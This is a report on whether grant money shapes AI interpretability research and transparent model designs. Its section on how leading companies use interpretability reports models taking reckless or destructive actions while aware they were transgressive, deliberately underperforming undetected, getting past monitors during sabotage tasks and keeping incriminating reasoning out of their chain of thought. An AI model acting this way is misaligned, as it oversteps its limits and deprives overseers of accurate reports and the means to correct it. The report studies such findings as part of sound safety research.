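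### An open model can still be opaque

Anyone can download the finished network of an open-weight model, but the developer may keep the training data and methods private. The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model* says that most models described as open source are of this kind. With a fully open model such as Olmo 3, researchers also get the data, the code and checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training.

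Access to training data and checkpoints makes new kinds of research possible. Yuan He and colleagues needed the training data to count how often names appeared in it, so they could study how that frequency affects a model's handling of facts that should be equivalent. With checkpoints, researchers can also find out when during training an ability appeared.

Shared models and computing don't make the network itself readable. Thomas Fel, who studies vision models at Harvard's Kempner Institute, prefers the term "glass box" to "black box". "We can see it, we just don't know what it means yet," he said in the Harvard Gazette's *‘A beautiful puzzle’*. A transparent architecture is meant to let researchers understand what they see.

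Users of Olmo 3 can read the model's chain of thought, but that text may leave out what determined the answer. The Decoder overstates this access when it says that users can see exactly how the model reaches its conclusions.

A model can also be transparent without being open. A company could predict reoffending with Rudin's three rules and keep them secret. Its staff would understand every prediction, but a defendant could not check them. Funders who want the public to benefit need to ask for both transparency and openness.

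Open models can still help people who design transparent ones, because a new design needs a fair comparison. The open models that Guide Labs used for comparison were trained with more computing than its own. A team that starts from a fully open model can train its own design on the same data, in the same order, so that only the architecture differs. Olmicro suits this well because Ai2 published its training code and short experiments comparing designs under matched conditions. A university could also afford to retrain the smallest Olmicro model.

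### Infrastructure or project grants?

George Mason University's *NSF CAREER award allows researcher to look under AI's hood* (2026) describes a five-year, $674,100 grant for Ziyu Yao to develop methods for understanding language models. NDIF's $9 million would pay for about 13 grants of that size. The recipients would have salaries and students, but not necessarily a machine that could hold a large model. A shared service can help many more people, including students who could not win a grant of their own.

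That advantage depends on how many people use the service. If, hypothetically, 300 researchers ran experiments on NDIF during its four years, it would cost $30,000 per researcher, but with only 30 it would cost $300,000 per researcher. A count of active users would therefore be more useful to NSF than the size of a chat group.

Project grants are still needed to pay the people who use shared infrastructure. Bau's group relies on both. Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University large language model interpretability research* (2024) records $1,095,017 over two years for the group's research, separate from NSF's money for NDIF.

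Shared services also have running costs. HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models* shows that NSF's agreement with Northeastern ends in April 2028 and lists no non-federal funding. Experiments that depend on a service stop working when it loses its funding, whereas papers remain after a project grant ends. NDIF has reduced this risk by publishing its software, so another institution with the hardware could take over, but running a service can be expensive. NSF offered a single organisation up to $35 million over five years just to operate the National AI Research Resource, a broader service that shares AI computing and data across the country.

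Dependence on a supplier is a related worry. Nvidia gains from OMAI if scientists build their methods around its processors, and Ai2 will eventually have to replace the ones it has. The European pilot gives some reassurance, because Heithoff and colleagues moved the core of NDIF's software to processors from AMD, Nvidia's rival, with only minor changes to the code that runs the models. They had more trouble with the university cluster's rules, which limited how long a program could run and didn't allow the packaging system that NDIF uses.

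For transparent architectures, the more serious drawback is a pull towards standard designs. NNsight can work with almost any network written in PyTorch, a popular programming framework, but people build tools and tutorials around the most widely used models. *nnterp* (2025), a library built on NNsight, gives researchers one set of commands for many transformers, the standard design for language models, so they can easily repeat an experiment on another transformer. Someone who invents a design with different parts has to adapt the tools first, and has fewer published results for comparison.

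NDIF helps researchers study models too large for their own hardware, but most architecture researchers don't have that problem yet. Guide Labs' model has 8 billion weights, which take up 16 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit easily on one good processor. Training such a model is expensive, but NDIF is designed for experiments on models that are already trained. OMAI does have a cluster for training, but Ai2 leads the work, and other researchers benefit mainly from what it releases. A university team with a promising readable design can therefore get good data and a fair baseline for free, but still needs a project grant or a company to pay for the training run.

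## Does grant money change what researchers study?

Project grants pay for people's time, so they can draw researchers into a subject they would otherwise ignore. Studies of medicine and energy suggest that grants aimed at a topic sometimes do this, but in medicine researchers' shifts were small, expensive and temporary. Nobody seems to have run a comparable study on interpretability. Papers on AI safety, including interpretability, have multiplied since 2019, but most of the new ones have no visible link to the field's best-known organisations and funders.

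### Why a rise in papers proves little

Papers on explainable AI multiplied after DARPA published its XAI call in August 2016, but comparing the number of papers before and after the call can't separate its effect from other causes. Papers on deep learning also multiplied, which gave researchers many more opaque models to explain. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016 and in effect since 2018, gave companies a new legal reason to care about explanations because it entitles people to information about the logic behind some automated decisions.

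A comparison group can separate some of them. Suppose a funder gives 100 researchers a total of $20 million to work on explainability. The table compares their papers in the three years before and after the grants with those of two other groups. All the numbers are invented.

| Group of 100 researchers | Papers before | Papers after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant winners | 40 | 120 | 80 |
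| Similar researchers who did not apply | 40 | 100 | 60 |
| Rejected applicants | 40 | 110 | 70 |

The grant winners published 80 extra papers, at $250,000 each, and the funder's annual report would probably mention this. Researchers who never applied also published 60 more, presumably because the subject was growing. If the winners would have followed the same trend without grants, the grants added only 20 papers, at $1 million each.

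Even 20 may be too many, because people who apply for an explainability grant are probably more interested in the subject than people who don't, and might have published more on it anyway. Winners published only 10 more than rejected applicants, who share that interest.

However, the call may have prompted the rejected applicants to start on the subject. If so, the programme caused 20 extra papers among the winners and 10 among the rejected applicants, or 30 in total. The table is therefore consistent with the programme having added either 10 papers or 30, depending on why the rejected applicants took up the subject.

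### What it costs to move a scientist

The best-known evidence comes from medical research. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Harvard Business School economist Kyle Myers studied targeted funding calls from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which mostly lets scientists propose their own topics. Each call set aside roughly $2–3 million for a narrow subject, such as treatments for opioid abuse.

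Myers first looked at who applied. The data covered 20.2 million pairings of a scientist with a call, and software scored how closely each call matched the scientist's earlier publications. On average, a scientist applied to about one call in 1,800. Budget size made some difference, but similarity mattered far more. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity had an effect about 100 times larger than being at the 80th percentile.

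Comparing the two effects shows that shifting research direction by one standard deviation, a common measure of spread, took a fourfold increase in funds. An earlier version of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the cost at an extra $1 million a year.

Even a small change of topic can take much more grant money. In an example from Myers's online appendix to *The Elasticity of Science*, a scientist has just tested a Zika vaccine on monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine on monkeys would be an unusually similar next project, while testing a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV would be about as similar as the average next project. It takes roughly four times the money to make the HIV-relative project as attractive as the dengue project.

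These are expected sums, which depend on the chance of winning as well as the size of the award. A one-in-four chance of $2 million, for instance, has an expected value of $500,000. In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, a plain summary for the London School of Economics, Myers (2019) estimated that scientists would expect roughly $4 million before changing their work by 30%, far more than NIH awards through any of its common grants.

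Myers then asked whether winning a grant changed researchers' work. NIH reviewers score proposals by scientific field, but the money comes from institutes that each cover particular diseases. Two equally good proposals can therefore have different chances because one institute has more money left. Myers compared such applicants, which largely removes the problem that winners tend to be better scientists. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the subject of the call for proposals, but both effects faded after four to five years.

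Targeted calls may still be worth the money. Myers found that they attracted more productive scientists, whose extra output might more than cover the cost of getting them to change topics.

The price is best treated as approximate. NIH staff told Myers that they often used targeted calls to fund subjects on which they had no active grants. Scientists may have had good reasons to avoid those subjects, so part of the price may reflect unattractive topics rather than the difficulty of switching. The method also relies on publication records to measure a change of direction, so it can't show how a call affects a student choosing a first topic.

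### Winners, losers and people who never applied

Later studies disagree about how much winning matters, partly because they compare the winners with different people.

*Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues, 2026) followed scientists with grants from the US Department of Energy and NSF. After the award, their work moved closer to the grant's topic than the work of matched researchers did. The effect was largest for ARPA-E, an energy agency modelled on DARPA that seeks out people from outside clean energy. General calls from NSF's regular divisions had a smaller effect. This is encouraging for DARPA's approach, though matching researchers on their past work can't fully account for interests they were about to pursue anyway.

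The Swedish evidence is closer to the third row of the invented table. *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?* (Mancuso and Broström, 2026) examines targeted calls from the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research, comparing winners, rejected applicants and similar researchers who had not applied. Applicants moved towards the call's subject more than non-applicants did, but winners and rejected applicants did not differ significantly in how far they moved.

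Mancuso and Broström don't claim to know whether the call caused the shift or the applicants were already heading that way. If the call caused it, the foundation influenced many people it never paid. Otherwise, the grants changed the direction of research very little.

A third study, *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?* by the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), examined grants in Norway and Switzerland. It found no clear evidence that targeted funding changed researchers' topics more than open funding, which supports projects researchers choose themselves. Papers that credited a targeted grant had a distinctive focus, but the researchers' work as a whole changed gradually, and about as much as under open funding. A funder who reads only the papers that acknowledge its grants would therefore overestimate the change. RoRI cautions that "targeted" covers very different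 programmes and that the study looked only at publications.

An older study may explain why losing a grant competition often matters less than one would expect. *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) examined every application for a standard NIH grant from 1980 to 2000. A grant worth about $1.7 million led to one additional publication over five years, an increase of 7%. Jacob and Lefgren attribute the small effect to competition among funders, since a good scientist whom NIH turns down can often find the money elsewhere.

 

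Together, the studies suggest that a call for proposals strongly affects who applies, and that winning a grant has a weaker and less certain effect on what applicants do next.

### Would AI researchers respond in the same way?

Changing subject is cheaper in much of AI than in medicine, where a single piece of laboratory equipment routinely costs more than $100,000. Someone who has been training image classifiers can start studying a language model's internals with free software and public weights. A modest grant might make that switch attractive. Moving into transparent architectures costs more, as laboratory work does, because a new design needs a training run and perhaps thousands of labelled concepts.

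Unlike most virologists, however, a good interpretability researcher can take a company job that offers a much higher salary than a university and more computing than most grants would buy. By Jacob and Lefgren's logic, one more grant for mechanistic interpretability adds little if the same person would otherwise have done similar work at Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Employers compete less with grants for transparent architectures, but these grants may be harder to award, because few people already do this research and Myers's results suggest that others will be slow to apply. For example, most winners of NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems grants kept to the established methods of their own fields.

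AI also has far more newcomers. Grants pay for many doctoral students, who have no established line of work to abandon. Funders could therefore change what the field studies through its newcomers even if professors hardly changed topics, and studies that follow established scientists would miss most of the effect.

The length of a grant may matter too. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) offered US academics hypothetical grants with randomly chosen sizes and lengths. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but not those without tenure. These results come from survey answers rather than observed behaviour, but they suggest that a longer grant alone won't persuade an untenured researcher to risk working on an untested architecture.

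### Who pays for the growth in interpretability?

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, has the broadest count of AI safety research. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers released about 45,000 articles between 2018 and 2023, and that yearly output grew by 312%. Safety still made up only about 2% of AI research, because AI research as a whole was growing too. ETO defines safety very broadly, and its totals don't count interpretability separately. ETO's *Who cares about trust?* found that explainability was among the most common topics in clusters of research on trustworthy AI, and that nearly all of those clusters were growing fast.

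*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to classify 55,794 papers from their titles and abstracts. The papers had been accepted at three leading machine learning conferences, and the model classified 2,328 of them as AI safety.

| Year | Safety share | Safety papers | Accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
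| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (two of the three conferences) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

If safety had kept its 2019 share of conference papers, there would have been about 41 safety papers in 2025 instead of 744. Conference growth therefore explains only a small part of the increase, and researchers did turn towards the subject.

Interpretability is the largest category, with 657 papers, or 28% of the safety total. It overtook work on resisting attacks in 2023. Explainable AI is counted separately, so the 657 papers exclude much of the kind of work that XAI funded. The count has no category for transparent architectures.

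The same project searched the safety papers for links to a list of safety organisations and funders, and found them in about 600 of the roughly 2,300 available papers. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, or about 5% of those available. The next most frequent philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, appears in 10. Google DeepMind's researchers worked on 107 papers, OpenAI's on 74 and Anthropic's on 51, though authorship is only a rough guide to who paid.

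These figures cover safety research as a whole, and there seems to be no equivalent breakdown for interpretability. The published summary also doesn't include the number of papers that credit NSF, DARPA or other public agencies. An acknowledgement shows only that a funder contributed, so Open Philanthropy may have made some of the 120 papers possible and merely helped with others.

The share of safety papers linked to a listed organisation or funder fell from five of nine in 2019 to 150 of the 954 available papers, or 16%, in 2026. The number of papers without a link rose from 4 to 804, which accounts for about 85% of the growth. The search missed some links, perhaps a tenth of the affiliations, but too few to reverse the result.

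Staff numbers support the same conclusion. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the number of people doing technical AI safety work grew by about 21% a year, with interpretability among the three largest categories. At that rate the workforce would grow by less than half in two years, whereas the number of safety papers at the conferences rose more than sevenfold between 2023 and 2025.

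The established funders therefore can't have paid directly for most of the boom. They may still have helped to start it, since a new researcher can build on a funded group's methods without receiving a grant. Open Philanthropy's awards from its 2021 call came in April 2022, and interpretability took the lead the following year. But OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its success gave thousands of people a reason to wonder how language models work. The publication counts can't separate the two influences.

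### What happened when Washington withdrew money

The US government's changes to research funding in 2025 created an unplanned test of whether grant money affects what researchers study. Science News' *See the alarming extent of NIH and NSF funding cuts in 2025* reports that the administration terminated or froze more than 3,800 NIH and NSF grants, leaving about $3 billion unspent. Federal agencies also began screening grants for words such as "diversity" and "climate change".

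In *Science under Threat?*, Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026) studied how economists reacted, using 14,412 papers from 2020 to 2025. Economists circulate working papers before journals review them, so a change in what they write shows up quickly. The researchers used a language model to check the meaning of each flagged word in context, because "equity" in a paper on the stock market has nothing to do with race.

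At universities that relied heavily on NSF, the chance that an abstract used a flagged word in connection with gender, race or the environment fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to less dependent universities. Comparisons with British universities also showed a fall. The drop also appeared in papers that did not acknowledge NSF money, and Rohner and colleagues interpret this as self-censorship by researchers worried about future grants.

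The August revision of *Science under Threat?* (2026) measures dependence on federal funds in general. It attributes about half of the decline within the US to papers whose main question concerned one of the three subjects. The other half could be mostly a change of vocabulary, which is much easier for a researcher than a change of topic. The study found no clear drop in the number of papers by economists at the more dependent universities.

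Myers found that attracting scientists to a new subject took a great deal of money. The word list appears to have pushed economists away from certain subjects, or at least from naming them, although they were offered no money. These results are compatible because avoiding a word is easy and losing a grant can end a project. Acknowledgements are a poor measure of a funder's influence, since some of the people who reacted to the list had no federal grant to acknowledge.

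The closest evidence to AI comes from software engineering. *Political and Ideological Pressure in Software Engineering Research* (2026) describes how NSF cancelled two grants for GenderMag, a method for finding gender bias in software, weeks after approving the project's latest annual report. Some researchers changed direction to keep supporting their students, and publications on diversity in software engineering fell after a long rise. This is a case study without a comparison group, but the order of events is hard to explain unless funding affected what researchers studied.

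Research on fairness in AI, including the kind that NSF once funded with Amazon, is exposed to the same pressure. But the administration asks for interpretability research in its AI Action Plan. Researchers now have a reason to describe their work as interpretability, so the number of papers counted under that label could rise partly because of relabelling.

Nobody seems to have tracked what AI researchers did after losing a grant. *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers' demographic groups* (Oliveira, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines who lost 2,291 NIH grants, but not what those people studied next. The threat of large cuts could discourage long projects even if the cuts never happen. According to the Brennan Center, Congress largely rejected the science cuts proposed for 2026, but the president's request for 2027 would cut NSF by 55%.

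### Was XAI a catalyst?

The managers of DARPA's XAI programme concluded in 2021 that it had stimulated research both among its own teams and outside them. The claim about its own teams is plausible, since the results for ARPA-E suggest that a programme of this type can change what its researchers study, and XAI did push researchers into mixed teams. But Myers's findings suggest that most of the funded researchers were already working on similar topics, and that part of the effect will have faded since the contracts ended in 2021.

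The claim about everyone else is much harder to support. By 2015, a year before the call, researchers were already developing readable rule lists, ways to visualise what image networks detect, and methods for explaining any model from the outside. XAI cost about $18 million a year, less than 2% of the roughly $1 billion that NSF spent on computing research in 2024. Only 30% of the safety-related articles in ETO's data had an American author, which means that much of the growth happened in countries where DARPA was not the obvious funder.

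DARPA could still have had an influence out of proportion to its budget. By issuing the call, it showed researchers that a major funder considered explanation a serious problem, and "XAI" is still a common name for the field. If the Swedish applicants moved into the field because of the call rather than the grants, teams that DARPA rejected may have done the same.

DARPA knows who applied in 2016, so someone with access to the list could check this by comparing the later publications of winners, rejected applicants and similar researchers who never applied, as Mancuso and Broström did in Sweden. For now, the evidence supports the modest claim that XAI expanded the work of the teams it funded and may have encouraged others to join a field that was already growing.

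## Does grant money change what gets built?

Government grants helped pay for several well-known tools for explaining existing models. Company and investor money paid for the two most prominent transparent language models, and neither appears to be in commercial use. Leading AI companies now examine their models' internals as part of safety testing, but none seems to have reported changing a product's architecture to make it readable. Studies of US medical and defence funding show that public money can influence what companies build. However, these studies measure patents, investment and contracts, which would miss much of the benefit of transparency.

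A funder could point to three different results. A bank might use a new tool to explain its existing loan model, a laboratory might build a transparent model to study it, or a company might change the design of a system it sells. Only the last of these makes AI more transparent for the public by design. It is also the hardest to trace to a grant, because companies rarely publish the reasons for their designs.

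### Explanation tools with unexpected funders

Two of the best-known explanation tools, LIME and SHAP, were developed outside DARPA's XAI programme. Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). To explain one prediction, LIME makes many altered copies of the input, such as a photograph with patches hidden, and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple model that approximates the original model on inputs similar to the one being explained.

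"Why Should I Trust You?", the 2016 paper that introduced the explanation method LIME, reports an experiment with a deliberately bad classifier. It was trained on 20 pictures of wolves and huskies in which only the wolves stood in snow. Of 27 students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning, 10 trusted the classifier when they saw only its predictions, and 12 suspected it was using the snow. After they saw LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

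In another experiment, people used explanations to improve a model. A text classifier got 94% right on data like its training examples but only 57.3% on religious websites, because it relied on clues such as authors' names. Online workers with no training in machine learning marked the words they thought it should ignore, and the researchers retrained it without those words. Three rounds took just under 11 minutes of the workers' time and made the classifier much better on the websites without changing its architecture.

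LIME's acknowledgements list the US Office of Naval Research and TerraSwarm, a centre in a semiconductor research programme that DARPA co-sponsored. DARPA therefore helped fund LIME, but not through its XAI programme, for which it had not yet requested proposals when the paper came out in February 2016.

SHAP divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs, using a rule from game theory called Shapley values. Its developers tested the rule on a story about three men who together win $1 for each question their best scorer answers correctly. The first man answers five questions correctly, the second four and the third none, so they win $5. If the first man joins the game before the second, he adds $5 and the second adds nothing. In the opposite order, the second man adds $4 and the first only $1. Averaging the two orders gives the first man $3 and the second $2, and the third gets nothing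 because he never raises the prize. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) reports that the most common answer among 52 people asked to divide the prize matched SHAP much better than it matched rival methods.

The SHAP paper acknowledges funding from NSF, NIH and the American Cancer Society. It also thanks Ribeiro, one of LIME's developers, and the LIME paper thanks Scott Lundberg, who helped develop SHAP. A funder that traced only its own grants would miss this kind of help. SHAP and LIME show that a funder can help create a useful tool without running an explainability programme, but two famous successes can't show how often general research grants lead to one.

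### From Network Dissection to a public service

XAI's funding is easier to trace in the history of a method for labelling the units of image networks. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) used a large collection of pictures labelled for objects, parts, scenes, textures, materials and colours, and checked how closely each unit's responses matched each label. A unit that responded mainly to areas labelled "lamp", for example, would get that label. Raytheon BBN's team used the same idea in XAI.

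The researchers also compared single units with random combinations of units and found that the single units were significantly more interpretable. They compared networks with different architectures and training methods too, so a designer could have used the scores to choose a more interpretable network. But the method only measures interpretability and does not provide a transparent architecture.

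The original paper appeared in April 2017, about a month before the XAI teams began work. A longer version from that November, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), acknowledges an XAI contract. It also credits NSF, the Office of Naval Research, an MIT initiative, Toyota, Google, Amazon, Nvidia and Facebook, but doesn't give the amounts. DARPA helped to extend a method that already existed. It had published its call for proposals eight months before the original paper, so the prospect of a contract may have influenced the earlier work, but the acknowledgements don't show whether it did.

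David Bau, the first author, later led the team that built NDIF, a public research service. The early funding plausibly contributed to NDIF through Bau's career rather than through any product, but nobody can know what he would have studied without XAI.

### OpenAI's readable but expensive models

OpenAI's weight-sparse language models come much closer to transparent architectures. After each training step, Gao and colleagues set all but the largest weights in each part of the network to zero. They began with an ordinary network and gradually kept fewer weights. Each unit could take input from only a few others, which made the network less likely to spread one concept across many units.

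One of the resulting circuits (the parts of a network that perform a task) determines whether the model closes a list in Python code with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages that signal over the text so far, with a high average indicating that one list is inside another. In a made-up example, two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. The researchers therefore predicted that a very long list would cause the model to make a mistake, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Correctly predicting a failure is better evidence of understanding than a plausible description of the circuit.

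However, a researcher needed roughly a day to interpret each of three circuits, even though the team had chosen them partly because they looked simple. The four main components of the quotation mark circuit had 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit used 9 of them. The main channels in the bracket circuit had 283 connections, and the team doubted that anyone could trace that circuit without already knowing the task.

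*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in these models have an explainable role on their own, far more than in ordinary networks.

Besides needing more computing, larger models are harder to keep readable, and Gao and colleagues had trouble doing so beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They want to build sparse models about as capable as GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and look in them for patterns that might also occur in stronger models.

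They also tried using a sparse model to study an ordinary one, training it alongside the ordinary model with "bridges" that translate between the two at each layer. A researcher could change a readable feature in the sparse model, such as the type of quotation mark, and carry the change across to the ordinary model. This strongly affected which quotation mark the ordinary model chose, but had a weaker effect in a second task, deciding when to write a colon. If the method improves, a transparent design could become a tool for explaining existing models.

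All six authors worked at OpenAI. They acknowledge no grant but thank several outsiders for discussions, including Jake Mendel, who now works at Coefficient Giving. Grants may have supported some of the ideas behind the work, but the acknowledgements aren't enough to measure that.

### Guide Labs and its investors

Guide Labs' transparent model, Steerling-8B, leaves most of the network unchanged and makes the last stage readable. Just before choosing a word, the model rebuilds its internal state as a sum of named concepts, unnamed concepts learned in training, and a remainder. Because the last step is linear, the contributions of these parts add up exactly to each word's score. In an invented example, the word "butter" gets 2.1 points from "cooking", 0.6 from an unnamed concept and 0.3 from the remainder, for a total of 3.0. Removing "cooking" would cut the score to 0.9.

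Madsen and colleagues report that about 89% of the finished model's prediction comes through its concepts. That figure includes unnamed concepts, so it overstates how much of the prediction a person can read. Training the model to follow instructions made the named and unnamed concepts overlap more, and the team isn't sure why.

The gap with ordinary models also grew after instruction training, from about 10% to about 26% against five models of similar size, on a partly different set of tests. Those models' developers used different instruction training, so the concept module may not be responsible. But the small, constant loss that the team measured was in basic language prediction, and customers would care about the instruction-following version.

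One critic warned in a forum post, *Steerling-8B*, that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable even if those concepts did not affect its decisions. The design partly addresses this concern because the final score is the sum of the contributions, so removing one changes the score. A concept's label could still be misleading, as with information leakage in earlier concept bottleneck models. The large network that calculates the concept scores also remains opaque, and Guide Labs itself calls Steerling-8B "not a fully transparent model".

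Madsen and colleagues mention other transparent designs, all much smaller. Backpack language models attach several readable "sense" vectors to each word. PRISM combines a few learned prototypes, each tied to a group of similar training examples, so a reader can see which examples a prediction resembles.

Guide Labs raised $9 million in a first investment round led by Initialized Capital, as Chowdhry reported in *Guide Labs* (2025). Dataconomy reports that the round closed in November 2024 and that the company plans a larger model and API access. Those plans suggest that Steerling-8B is still a research prototype.

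The final training run was probably a small part of the cost. The rule of thumb of six calculations per weight per token gives:

6 × 8 billion × 1.35 trillion ≈ 6.5 × 10²² calculations

Under the assumptions used earlier for the Chinese language model, that takes about 45,000 chip-hours and costs about $90,000, not counting salaries, concept labelling or earlier experiments. If OpenAI's estimate held at this scale, a weight-sparse model that matched an ordinary model trained on this budget would cost $9 million to $90 million for computing alone. A large grant could therefore pay for a design like Guide Labs', but probably not for a weight-sparse model of similar ability.

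### How leading companies use interpretability

Anthropic used interpretability in its June 2026 safety assessment of Claude Mythos 5, which sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task. Analyses of the model's internals indicated that it was "aware that these actions are transgressive" while taking them. Behavioural tests alone could not easily have distinguished awareness from ignorance, and the two problems may need different remedies.

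*White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of Anthropic's work on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, describes one method. Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network, then estimated which of the autoencoder's features had influenced an answer. The features had labels such as "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", though a label can be wrong even when the feature did influence the answer. The autoencoder is a tool added to an existing model.

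OpenAI has relied heavily on its models' written reasoning, which is becoming less dependable. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a model that can control its chain of thought better than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes got past monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI concluded that it needed to develop ways of auditing models beyond reading their chain of thought, so it has its own reasons to pay for interpretability research.

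In the overview of the Astra system card, OpenAI credits the model's better alignment to changes in training, including how it chose data and graded answers. Park (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra System Card Confirms First Model to Reach Critical Cybersecurity Threshold*, attributes the model's less legible reasoning to an "opaque recurrence architecture". The overview doesn't mention a change in architecture, so this claim needs better evidence. If Park is right, OpenAI changed the architecture in a way that made the model's reasoning harder to read.

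Outsiders often can't check whether grant money has changed what companies build. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic did not disclose the architecture of Mythos 5 or Fable 5, the public version with more safeguards. A company could have made a design slightly more readable without telling anyone, though it would have little reason to hide an improvement that customers and regulators might welcome.

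| Work | Result so far | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Tool for existing models | US Navy research office; a chip research programme co-sponsored by DARPA |
| SHAP | Tool for existing models | NSF, NIH, American Cancer Society |
| Network Dissection, longer version | Tool for existing models | DARPA's XAI, NSF, companies and others |
| Weight-sparse transformers | Transparent models for research | OpenAI |
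| Steerling-8B | Partly transparent research model | Private investors |
| Anthropic's sparse autoencoders | Tool for the company's own models | Anthropic, apparently |

### What medical grants do for company patents

These cases can't show what would have happened without the money. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) were better able to test this in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, because NIH funding rules make the differences in funding between research areas partly random.

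Like Myers, the researchers relied on the separate budgets of NIH's disease institutes. Each institute funds applications in order of score until its money runs out, so applications just above and below the cut-off are of similar quality. Suppose that 10 applications on cell signalling in cancer fall near the line. On average 5 would be funded, but if 7 are, at $1.6 million each, the area receives a windfall of $3.2 million. The researchers compared areas that had received different windfalls and counted the company patents that followed, including those that drew on similar research without citing an NIH project.

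An extra $10 million in NIH funding for a research area led to about 2.7 more company patents, or one for every two or three grants. The plausible range is wide, from about zero to 5.3. A simpler comparison of funding changes gave a more precise estimate of 3.6, but it is more open to the objection that NIH was funding areas that were already promising.

Patenting in the related area rose overall, so the results give no sign that public money merely replaced companies' own research. More than half of the extra patents concerned diseases other than the one NIH had paid to study, so a funder that looked only for the product it had in mind would have missed most of the benefit.

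Patents on drugs in late trials or on the market were much rarer, at 0.08 per extra $10 million, or about one for every $125 million. At those rates, the roughly $73 million in XAI's listed budgets would produce about 20 company patents but less than one on a late-stage or marketed drug. This makes it much less surprising that no product changed after a single programme, though it isn't a forecast for explainable AI, because AI companies work differently from drug companies.

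### Should the funder specify what it wants?

*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of US Air Force call for proposals from small companies. Conventional calls named the product, such as a replacement for silver paint on advanced aircraft. From 2018, the Air Force also ran open calls, in which companies could suggest any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

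Three evaluators scored each application independently. The Air Force then ranked the applications and funded those above a cut-off. Howell and colleagues compared companies near the cut-off, where winners and losers should otherwise be similar. Their main sample had 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had not previously won an award from the programme. They followed the results until early 2023.

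| Result for the company | Effect of winning an open award | Compared with the sample average |
|---|---|---|
| Later defence contract outside the programme | +11.4 percentage points | +69% |
| Later venture capital investment | +12 points | +178% |
| A patent | +8.9 points | +79% |
| A highly original patent | +7 points | +194% |

Winning a conventional award had no positive effect on any of these results. It did make a company more likely to win further awards from the same programme, which suggests that the Air Force kept paying a small group of specialists.

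Open calls also attracted younger companies, which might have done better anyway. But the benefits did not depend on a company's age or size, and companies that had previously applied to conventional calls benefited too. Conventional awards on less specific topics also led to more patenting. The wording of the call therefore seems to have an effect of its own.

A start-up could propose a transparent architecture under an open call even if no official had thought to ask for one, but not under a call for tools to explain existing models. The result from the military's open calls may not fully apply to transparent architectures, though. Those calls encouraged companies to adapt technology they were already developing for private customers, and winners could hope to sell it to the military afterwards. Few customers are asking for transparent architectures, and a research grant to a university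 usually comes with no promise of a later sale.

### What patents and contracts miss

Patents reflect only part of what research contributes to industry. SSTI describes a study of 365,380 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2007. Only 8.4% led directly to a patent, but 30.8% produced research that company patents later cited. Even the larger figure leaves out trained researchers who join companies, and methods that engineers use without citing anyone.

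This kind of count misses even more of the value of interpretability research. OpenAI released its sparse models and the code for viewing their circuits for free, and researchers can build on them without filing a patent or signing a contract. Negative results can also be valuable, but if a funded study leads a company to abandon an unreliable explanation tool, nothing new appears in the patent records.

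Contracts have a different weakness. They show that someone bought a system but not whether anyone can understand it. Anduril, a defence technology company, got its first US government contract through an open Air Force award in 2019 and had won at least $756 million in military contracts by the end of 2023. Those contracts don't show whether an operator can follow the software's decisions. If a court replaced a proprietary risk score with Rudin's three rules, it would become more transparent, but its purchase records would show only that it had stopped paying for a product.

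To find out whether a grant changed a product's design, an evaluator would have to compare the design before and after the grant, ask the engineers why they changed it, and test whether users could follow the new version. None of the major programmes seems to have published such a study.

### Why products still use standard designs

Company research budgets explain much of the interpretability work at OpenAI and Anthropic, but not why those companies' products remain opaque. OpenAI could afford to develop transparent models for research and still judged weight-sparse designs too inefficient for leading systems. More grant money for the same design would run into the same inefficiency.

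Regulations such as the EU's data protection rules give companies a reason to explain some decisions. But they don't prescribe an architecture, and adding an explanation to an existing model is usually cheaper than replacing it. Such rules are therefore more likely to increase the use of tools like SHAP than to change how companies build their models.

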